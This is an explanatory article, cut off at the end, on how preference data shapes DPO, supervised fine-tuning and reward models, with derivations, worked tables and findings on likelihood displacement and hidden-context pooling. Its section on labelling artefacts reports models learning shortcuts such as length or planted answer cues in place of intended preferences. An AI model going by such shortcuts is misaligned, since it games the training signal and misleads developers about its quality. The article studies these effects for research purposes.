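# How the make-up of preference data and context-dependent labels affect DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reward models

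## Preference data and the three ways of training on it

Preference data record which of two texts a human or machine judge considered better. Developers of large language models use such data late in training, once a model has learned to continue a passage by training on a very large body of text but does not yet answer questions as an assistant should. Each preference pair contains a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response as chosen and the worse as rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists training on preference data alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and describes its effect as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

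Developers can use the pairs in three ways. They can train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They can apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Or they can discard the rejected responses and train the model to reproduce the chosen ones, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The three methods react differently when the data change, for reasons visible in their formulas.

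### One pair, from prompt to label

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt asking for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, along with two responses. The first argues from nutrition and history, citing pineapple's vitamin C and manganese and the topping's origin in 1960s Canada. The second argues from business, with claims about Hawaiian pizza's sales and supply chains. The two responses don't yet express a preference, because someone must first compare them.

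*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which about 40 hired contractors compared responses. A contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a comparison, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a second contractor would have reversed roughly a quarter of the labels.

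Recent pipelines use another model for much of this work. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the fine-tuned language model writes several responses to each prompt and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. For helpfulness prompts, the developers kept a pair only if the best score exceeded 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

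### The Bradley-Terry model

Training needs a link between verdicts and numbers. The usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that statisticians have used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is a single number that measures the strength of A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give σ(0) = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. For language models, the players are responses. The score of response y to prompt x is r(x, y), and the formula gives the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other.

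Predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the scores of both pizza essays changes no prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best model.

The formula's assumptions about human judges are less obvious. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Every response has a single true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two values being compared and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is the same for all prompts and responses. Under these assumptions, disagreement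 is noise around a shared score, so they don't describe two groups of readers who want different essays, each for a good reason.

Sun and colleagues also point out that preference data contains little evidence about any one response. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing models, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. That is over 26,000 comparisons per model, enough to estimate each model's strength from its own results. In preference data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate its score. A reward model therefore has to predict the score from features of the text, using what it has learned from all the other pairs. It can use any feature that correlates with winning, including features nobody meant to reward.

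### The three losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one; each loss below is for one pair, and training averages it over the dataset. For a reward model the loss is

L(reward model) = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The term in brackets is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and σ converts this difference into the probability that the reward model assigns to the label. A difference of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a difference of 2 gives 0.13, and a difference of −2, which puts the pair in the wrong order, gives 2.13. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Developers can use its score as the target for reinforcement learning, or sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N).

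DPO reaches a similar formula without the separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the usual goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is a high average reward at a small distance from a reference model, the fixed starting model against which they measure change. A setting β determines how strongly the goal holds the model to that reference. The best model under this goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

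r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and Z(x) is the rescaling term. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula yields

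L(DPO) = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

An essay's score now measures how much more probable it has become since training began. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. A smaller β requires a larger change in the probabilities. For the chosen response's score to lead by 2, its odds against the rejected response have to grow by a factor of e^20 when β is 0.1, but only by e^4 when β is 0.5.

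SFT on the chosen responses has the simplest loss, which Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, set beside the DPO loss:

L(SFT) = −log π(y⁺|x)

The SFT loss does not include the rejected response. If someone replaced the losing pizza essay with gibberish, SFT would produce exactly the same model. The reward-model and DPO losses would change, because they depend only on the difference between the two responses. For the same reason, they carry no direct information about whether both essays are excellent or both are poor. If a label is reversed, reward-model and DPO training lower the score they would have raised, whereas SFT trains the model to copy the other response, which may be nearly as good.

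Rafailov and colleagues used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts for both DPO and SFT. A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, while SFT on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the starting model. One plausible explanation is that a similar model had written the chosen summaries, so there was little to learn from copying them and more to learn from how they differed from the rejected ones. The experiment does not rule out other explanations.

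### What a dataset builder can change

The composition of preference data includes which prompts are used, who or what wrote the responses, how good each response is, and how far apart the two responses in a pair are in quality (the preference gap). Datasets whose labels look alike can differ a good deal in composition. In the dataset that *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents, an expert wrote the chosen response in 91% of the 5,386 pairs, so who wrote a response largely predicts whether it was chosen. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen responses for pairs meant to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. One was a collection of refusals written by people, and the other was the model itself, which refused when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told it to. The developers adopted the model's own refusals,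 so both responses in a pair had the same author.

A builder can also keep the same two texts and change the form of the label. The simplest form is binary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats a label as a direction plus a strength on an ordered scale, with larger numbers for clearer preferences. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the public dataset MultiPref has four annotations per comparison, each marked slight or clear, and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Much of this detail is lost before training because the usual practice, according to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), is to assume that people share one set of preferences and merge their labels by majority vote or a similar rule. Under majority vote, a four-to-nil split and a three-to-one split produce the same label.

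The remaining choice is the context that goes with the label. A conditional label holds only under a stated context, which may be a criterion, a user profile or a system prompt, and it may reverse under another. For example, the first pizza essay wins if the criterion is using verified nutritional facts and historical data, but the second wins if the criterion is considering the economic impact on the food industry. Pitis and colleagues also give these contexts as stories, in which one student is writing for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business competition.

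The pizza sample belongs to their "reasonable preference reversal" (RPR) datasets, which contain over 20,000 combinations of prompt, context and label. For every context there is another that reverses the preference, so a predictor that ignores the context can only guess. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and in a small check people agreed with at least 95% of the labels. That figure owes something to the design, since the builders accepted samples that are rather easy to judge once the context is known in exchange for fewer ambiguous ones. Ordinary requests are seldom so tidy. The Bradley-Terry formula survives the change if the score may depend on the context z as well:

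P(A beats B, given z) = σ( r(x, z, A) − r(x, z, B) )

If a record keeps the label but omits the criterion, the criterion becomes hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define as information that affects the annotations but does not reach the model that learns from them. The most common example is the annotator's identity. Another is the purpose of the comparison. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset people judged helpfulness, and in another they judged harmlessness. If a developer trains a single reward model on both parts, the model does not receive the purpose of each comparison. Pooled labels are labels from several contexts with the context removed.

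Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback produces an assistant that seldom mentions the grant, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who needed to know about it. The problem arises even though every annotator reported a real preference, because the data did not record their family income.

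### Labelling artefacts

Suppose annotators pick the nutrition essay, which is the longer of the two, and the chosen response in most other pairs is also merely longer. A reward model can then lower its loss by giving longer responses higher scores. This link between length and preference is a labelling artefact, a regularity that comes from how people made or labelled the data and that a model can learn instead of the intended preference. Its strength varies between datasets. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, when one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one wins 73% of judgments. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Length is sometimes relevant, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for.

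An artefact can arise even when every label is correct. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports DPO training on 8,000 multiple-choice questions in which the chosen response was always the correct letter and every prompt also contained a cue pointing to it. The models learned to rely on the cue. When the experimenters moved it to a wrong option, the scores of the model trained with β at 0.05 favoured that option on 81% of test questions, compared with 6% when there was no cue. With β at 0.1, the figures were 62% and 14%. These figures come from the models' scores for the answer letters, because their short test outputs broke off before giving an answer.

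It is therefore hard to tell why a changed dataset yields a better score. The model may have learned the intended preference more fully. It may have picked up a habit, such as writing at length, that scores well in the evaluation. Or the new chosen responses may be better texts, in which case SFT might have done as well. Builders often change several properties of the data at once. For example, the LLM-jp-4 pipeline keeps only pairs with a high best score and a wide score gap. This rule raises the quality of the chosen responses, enlarges the preference gap and removes some prompts, so a better model would not show which of the three changes had helped.

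*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) separates some of these causes. Within each model size, it keeps the prompts, chosen responses, starting model and training budget fixed and varies only the source of the rejected responses. Any systematic difference in the results must then come from the rejected responses, although it could be due to their length or style rather than their quality.

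## What the loss functions imply about the mix of chosen and rejected responses

Replacing the rejected responses in a dataset changes the model that DPO training aims at, even if every chosen response stays the same. Pan and colleagues work out what that model is. They fix a prompt and describe the data by two distributions: π_w(y) is the share of pairs in which response y is the chosen one, and π_l(y) is the share in which it is the rejected one. With unlimited data and complete training, DPO then ends at

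π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ π_w(y) / π_l(y) ]^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### Deriving the optimum

Pan and colleagues prove the result by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. It also follows from looking at two responses at a time. Write s(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] for the score that DPO assigns to response y, and take any two responses a and b. If the builder draws chosen and rejected responses independently, a beats b in a share π_w(a)π_l(b) of all pairs, and b beats a in a share π_w(b)π_l(a). With d = s(a) − s(b), these pairs add to the loss

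−π_w(a)π_l(b) log σ(d) − π_w(b)π_l(a) log σ(−d)

This is the loss of a forecaster who predicts a biased coin, and it is smallest when the forecast σ(d) equals a's actual share of the wins. Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, that happens at

d = log [ π_w(a)/π_l(a) ] − log [ π_w(b)/π_l(b) ]

Setting s(y) to log [π_w(y)/π_l(y)] plus a constant meets this condition for every pair of responses. Substituting the definition of s, dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the formula.

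Suppose a model can give only three responses, A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, π_ref | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of chosen responses, π_w | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of rejected responses, π_l | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Ratio π_w/π_l | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.7% |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | 33.1% | 66.3% | 0.6% |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

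A is the most common chosen response, but it is just as common among the rejected ones, so its probability falls relative to B's. At β = 0.1 the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and B gets almost all of the probability.

The rejected responses have as much influence here as the chosen ones. If the rejected shares were 30%, 40% and 30%, with nothing else changed, the optimum at β = 0.1 would give A 99.7% and B 0.3%. Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters more. They argue that changes to the rejected distribution often affect responses that are rarely chosen. If C were two bad responses, moving rejections from one to the other would hardly alter the result, as long as both were still rejected much more often than chosen. The formula alone does not establish that this is true of typical datasets.

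They also describe the chosen responses as a limit on what DPO can achieve, and point out that the optimum is π_w when β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. The limit is looser at smaller β. With β = 0.1, the chosen shares in the table and rejected responses from the reference model, the optimum gives B a probability of 96%, although B makes up 40% of the chosen responses. If B is the best of the three, the trained model's responses are better on average than the chosen responses it was trained on.

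The formula has the same form as the optimal policy for the reinforcement learning objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, with log(π_w/π_l) in place of the reward. So DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges' preferences. For example, if one author wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones, the reward measures which of the two is more likely to have written a given response.

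### When the two responses are not independent

The assumption that chosen and rejected responses are independent fits a dataset that takes them from separate sources. More commonly, a judge picks the better of two responses, which breaks the assumption because whether a response is chosen then depends on the response it was compared with.

Suppose 20% of pairs compare A with B, and A wins 60% of them. The other 80% compare B with C, and B wins 90% of those. B is then the chosen response in 80% of all pairs and the rejected one in 20%, a ratio of 4. A is chosen in 12% and rejected in 8%, a ratio of 1.5. B's ratio is higher because most of its comparisons are with C, a weaker response. The density-ratio formula therefore moves probability from A to B. The DPO loss does the opposite, because it is smallest when the model gives A a 60% chance of beating B.

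Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study data in which a judge compares the responses. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution. Under these assumptions, DPO is maximum-likelihood estimation of the rewards behind the labels. The choice of pairs then determines how precisely training recovers those rewards, but not which rewards it targets. The mix of responses does change the target in Pan and colleagues' analysis, because there the builder decides in advance which source wins.

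### The ideal rejected responses

One can also read the density-ratio formula backwards and ask which rejected responses would lead DPO to a desired model π*. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, give the answer for chosen responses that come from the reference model:

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ π_ref(y) / π*(y) ]^β

They derive it differently, but their result is the same equation with π_w set to π_ref and solved for π_l. Their assumption that π_w equals π_ref is roughly right when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses.

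Suppose we want the model to give A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%, starting from the reference model in the table. At β = 0.1, the ideal shares of A, B and C among the rejected responses are 63%, 27% and 10%, close to the reference model's 60%, 30% and 10%. The exponent 1/β magnifies small differences between the chosen and rejected shares, so a modest change in the model needs only a slight imbalance between them. Very poor rejected responses would push the model well past the target.

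Won and colleagues tested the formula on small artificial distributions, where they could choose the target and compute the rejected distribution exactly. DPO converged to the target, while four other training objectives did not get as close. The formula can't be used directly with real language models because it requires π*, and anyone who could compute π* would not need DPO.

### Fresh rejected responses and SFT

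Pan and colleagues also analyse DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed but the model being trained generates new rejected responses at every step, rather than using a fixed set. They find that this is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

The gradient of the DPO loss, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters θ, is

−β · E { σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ] }

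where E is the average over pairs, ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and m is the lead of the chosen response's score over the rejected one's. Near m = 0 the weight σ(−m) is about 1/2 − m/4. Take the constant 1/2 first. The rejected responses come from the model itself, and the average of ∇ log π(y) over a model's own responses is always zero, because its probabilities must add up to 1 before and after any change. The rejected term drops out, and what remains is half the SFT gradient times β. The term with m/4 adds a pull towards the reference model. Altogether,

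∇L(DPO) ≈ (β/2) · ∇ [ L(SFT) + (β/2) · KL(π‖π_ref) ]

Here KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, a standard measure of how far it has moved.

Pan and colleagues state the approximation for small β and note that practitioners often use values between 0.03 and 0.1. But its accuracy depends on m, which is β times a difference of log-probabilities that grows during training. At m = 1, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. At m = 2, the true weight is 0.12 and the approximation gives 0. A small β therefore only delays the point at which the approximation becomes inaccurate. The penalty is also less certain than the SFT term, since the proof omits other terms of the same order in β.

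The endpoint of training gives a second check. The density-ratio formula must still hold there, now with π_l equal to the trained model π. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_w(y)^(1/(1+β)) · π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β))

For the chosen shares in the table and β = 0.1, this gives 51%, 39% and 10%, compared with 50%, 40% and 10% for perfect SFT. With the fixed rejected responses in the table, the same β gave B 99.8%. So the reduction to SFT holds at the endpoint if chosen and rejected responses are independent, the model can represent any distribution, and training has a constant supply of new rejected responses. A dataset that the starting model wrote in advance does not provide those new responses. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, this online DPO and continued SFT scored within two points of each other on every benchmark.

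### Responses that the data leave out

Pan and colleagues also prove that a response that appears in no pair keeps its probability after a DPO update. They conclude that DPO cannot promote good responses that the data do not cover. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the same result without assuming that chosen and rejected responses are independent.

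The proof assumes that the log-ratio log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] of each response can be updated independently. This is not true even of a simple lookup table with one adjustable number per response, which a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns into probabilities. Starting from the reference model above, suppose one update prefers A to B, raising A's number by 0.5 and lowering B's by 0.5. C appears in no pair, but its probability falls from 10% to 7.9% because A gains more than B loses. If the update prefers B to A instead, C rises to 10.4%. In a table, only the odds between two responses that appear in no pair stay fixed.

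Language models also share parameters across responses. The simplest case, which Han and colleagues include in their analysis, describes each response by a list of features φ(y) and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. One update on a pair then changes the score of any response y in proportion to

φ(y) · [ φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) ]

where the dot denotes the inner product, which is large when two lists point the same way. An absent response that resembles the chosen one rises, and one that resembles the rejected one falls. Kim and colleagues saw this in a real model. After one step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly moved, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely.

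The theorem as stated therefore does not hold for real networks. The advice to include good responses in the data still holds in a weaker form, because training changes the probability of a missing response only as a side effect of updates on other responses.

### The dominance of the rejected response

Kim and colleagues also prove that the DPO loss stays the same if one multiplies the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor and spreads the remainder over other responses in any way. This result does not depend on being able to adjust each response's probability separately. For example, a model that gives the chosen response 40% and the rejected one 10% has the same loss as a model that gives them 4% and 1%, regardless of how the second model distributes the other 95%.

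In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that the rejected response dominates training. For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected one. The imbalance grows as training makes the rejected response less likely relative to the chosen one, and the loss can approach zero solely because the rejected response's probability does.

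However, the fourfold figure depends on the unit of measurement. The two derivatives are equal and opposite when taken with respect to log-probability, as the gradient formula above shows. The softmax that turns a network's scores into probabilities also cancels most of the imbalance. Cho and colleagues' stronger point is that a low loss does not guarantee that the chosen response is likely.

A rejected response can account for much of the change in the model even if replacing it with a worse one would make little difference to the result. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' claim that the quality of chosen responses matters more.

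One common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues object that at a typical setting, with β at 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the SFT loss, the SFT part pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO part. Comparisons of DPO with SFT are hard to interpret when the DPO run includes this much SFT. Cho and colleagues instead mix some of the reference model's probability into the rejected term, which removes the incentive to drive the rejected response's probability to zero.

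### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as the DPO loss falls. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Some displacement occurs even in the ideal solution. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls from −0.97 to −1.23 at the exact optimum, because A was often chosen and just as often rejected. Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they trained each model on one prompt and one pair, so that no response was both chosen and rejected. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token (a word or piece of a word). They first fine-tuned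 the models on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes".

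In their explanation, a language model stores each token as a vector and scores it by taking the inner product with another vector that summarises the text so far. DPO moves the summary in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate measures negativity and the second emphasis, with the chosen token "No" at (1, 0), the rejected token "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). The subtraction cancels the negativity the two answers share, and the small remainder, −0.2, happens to point towards "Yes". A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, of "No" by −0.2 and of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

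For longer responses they derive a similarity score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's summary vectors over the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

where ‖H⁺‖² is the inner product of H⁺ with itself. A higher score should mean more displacement. The researchers split UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into groups of 512 pairs by CHES score and trained a model on each group. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses fell, and in the low-scoring groups they rose. Grouping the pairs by how many edits separate the two texts predicted nothing of the kind. Length complicates this result, because high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response and low-scoring pairs a longer chosen one. The experiment therefore does not cleanly separate similarity from length.

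In the most worrying result, safety training with DPO made two already fairly safe models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding the SFT loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

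This result conflicts with the density-ratio formula, and breaking the ties at random made little difference. According to the formula, random labels should have no net effect on refusals, because they make the chosen and rejected refusals alike on average, while the pairs that prefer a refusal to a non-refusal should make refusals more common. The formula probably fails here because of two idealisations. With one pair per prompt, random labels cannot cancel out, and in a network with shared parameters, each update also changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair.

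### Whether displacement is a fault

Won and colleagues regard displacement as a normal part of learning broad preferences, because the preferences in instruction-following data cover many styles and goals at once. The model therefore has to spread its probability more widely, and the chosen responses, which were already likely, lose some of it. To test this, they built a variant of DPO that raises the probability of the chosen response without raising that of the rejected one. The variant did better than standard DPO on knowledge questions. Its results on Arena-Hard, a test of general instruction-following, were mixed. After training on one dataset it scored 24.0%, below all four standard DPO runs (25.4% to 30.0%). After training on another it scored 19.6%, above one of the four standard runs on that dataset.

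Razin and colleagues also acknowledge that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. The two sides also differ little on tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where the probability lost by one correct answer seldom goes to another.

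They differ about the cause. Won and colleagues classify UltraFeedback as a broad dataset, yet the groups with low CHES scores that Razin and colleagues took from it showed no displacement. Breadth alone is therefore not enough to cause displacement, unless selecting by CHES also selected narrower preferences. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds the starting model as a factor, since a response that SFT has already made likely can gain the probability that the responses in a pair lose. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still describes the theory as partial.

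## What the mathematics says when labels depend on context

The formulas so far assume that a label depends only on the two responses being compared. Suppose instead that it also depends on context, and that annotators compare responses A and B in two contexts. Context 1 supplies 70% of the labels, and annotators prefer A 90% of the time in it. Context 2 supplies the other 30%, and annotators prefer A only 10% of the time in it. If the developer pools the labels, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them.

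### The same labels under three methods

To predict A's 66% share of the wins, a reward model must score A higher than B by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. SFT copies the chosen responses, so it produces A 66% of the time. DPO needs the same gap as the reward model, so if the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds of producing A over B must reach (0.66/0.34)^10, or about 760 to 1. The density-ratio formula does not apply here, because every pair compares A with B.

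| | Pooled labels | Context 1 shown | Context 2 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels won by A | 66% | 90% | 10% |
| Reward gap, A minus B | 0.66 | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| Probability of A after SFT | 66% | 90% | 10% |
| Odds after DPO, β = 0.1 | 760 to 1 for A | 3.5 billion to 1 for A | 3.5 billion to 1 for B |

These theoretical optima assume unlimited labels, a model that can represent any probabilities, and training that continues until the loss can fall no further. A real training run would not reach odds of billions to one. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO on conflicting labels favoured the majority's preferences in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, which supports the direction of the effect but not the figure of 760.

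Pooling harms the people in context 2 under all three methods, but to different degrees. They still get B a third of the time after SFT, but almost never after DPO. This difference comes from β rather than the labels. At β = 0.5 the DPO odds are 3.8 to 1, and at β = 1 they are 66 to 34, the same as for SFT. Best-of-N sampling with the reward model would pick A whenever A was among the samples, even though the reward gap is a moderate 0.66.

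The pooled gap also differs from the average of the two gaps, which is 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.88. The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so averaging probabilities and then converting to a gap gives a different answer from averaging the gaps. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that the average is the right target for a model that must serve everyone. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change its labels. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores ranks responses the same way whatever constants are added. They also say that how to combine preferences is a social and political question.

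### Borda count

With only two responses, pooled training at least prefers the one that wins more labels. With three or more even that can fail. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the chance that it wins against a response picked at random, in a context picked at random. With n responses,

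BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_c P(a beats c)

where the comparison of a with itself counts as one half. The theorem says that a reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). It assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The proof needs only the condition for the lowest loss. There, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which means

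Σ_c σ( r(a) − r(c) ) = Σ_c P(a beats c)

The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a has in the data. A higher score r(a) raises every term on the left except the comparison of a with itself. So if a has a higher score than b, its predicted total is higher, and its actual total must be higher too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with three responses in which the Borda winner does not have the highest average value:

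| Share of contexts | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average value** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average, and it beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons. But B has a higher Borda count than A because it beats C in 90%. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates. The best fit puts B 0.15 above A, so the reward model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, although the actual rate is 60%. DPO with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability would make B about four times as likely as A. SFT would rank the responses in the same order as DPO but give B a much smaller lead over A. It would produce B 43% of the time, A 40% and C 17%, because a response's share of the chosen texts is proportional to its number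 of wins.

Borda count goes wrong here because it uses only the order of the responses within each context. In the largest group, A is 7 points better than B, but Borda count treats this the same as B's 1-point lead over C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring extreme values can be good or bad. Ignoring them hurt the low-income students in their Pell Grant example, but a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

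Some hidden context does not harm the ranking. Borda count and average value provably rank responses the same way if the context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's value, except for some unusual distributions. The two rankings can differ when a context systematically favours some responses over others.

The theorem assumes that, within a context, annotators always choose the response with the higher value and pick at random if the values are equal. Anything that makes an annotator inconsistent, including carelessness, therefore counts as part of the context. Shirali and colleagues instead let each group choose according to its own Bradley-Terry model, and prove that DPO still follows Borda count. DPO's scores measure how much a response's probability has grown relative to the reference model, so a response that was rare before training can have the highest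 Borda count and still be rare afterwards.

### Adding a response can change the winner

When labels depend on hidden context, the choice of pairs can change the target of training, and Han and colleagues' guarantee to the contrary fails. A response's Borda count depends on the responses it is compared with, and those depend on which responses the builder put into the dataset.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size judge two responses. One group values A at 6 and B at 1, while the other values A at 3 and B at 9. B has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and wins 50.2% of comparisons between them. The builder then adds a response C that everyone values at 2. A beats C in 86% of comparisons because both groups prefer A, while B beats C in only 63% because one group prefers C. The Borda counts become 0.62 for A and 0.55 for B, so pooled training now prefers A, although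 nobody's view of A or B has changed. In a variant where everyone values C at 4, raising C's share of the responses from 2% to 4% changes the winner. A and B are almost tied in these examples, which makes the result unusually easy to reverse.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, the researchers treated the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions as responses. In 306 questions, or 20%, changing how often each option appeared could have altered the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could have altered the winner. This evidence is indirect because respondents each picked one option instead of comparing pairs, so the researchers had to infer how much each group valued each option. The survey questions may also divide people more, or less, than typical prompts do.

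In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average value pooled training can lose in the worst case. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average that training achieves. A model that always gave B in the three-response table would have a distortion of 6/2.8, or about 2.1. They assume that every user follows a Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 and a number k that sets how reliably users choose the response they value more.

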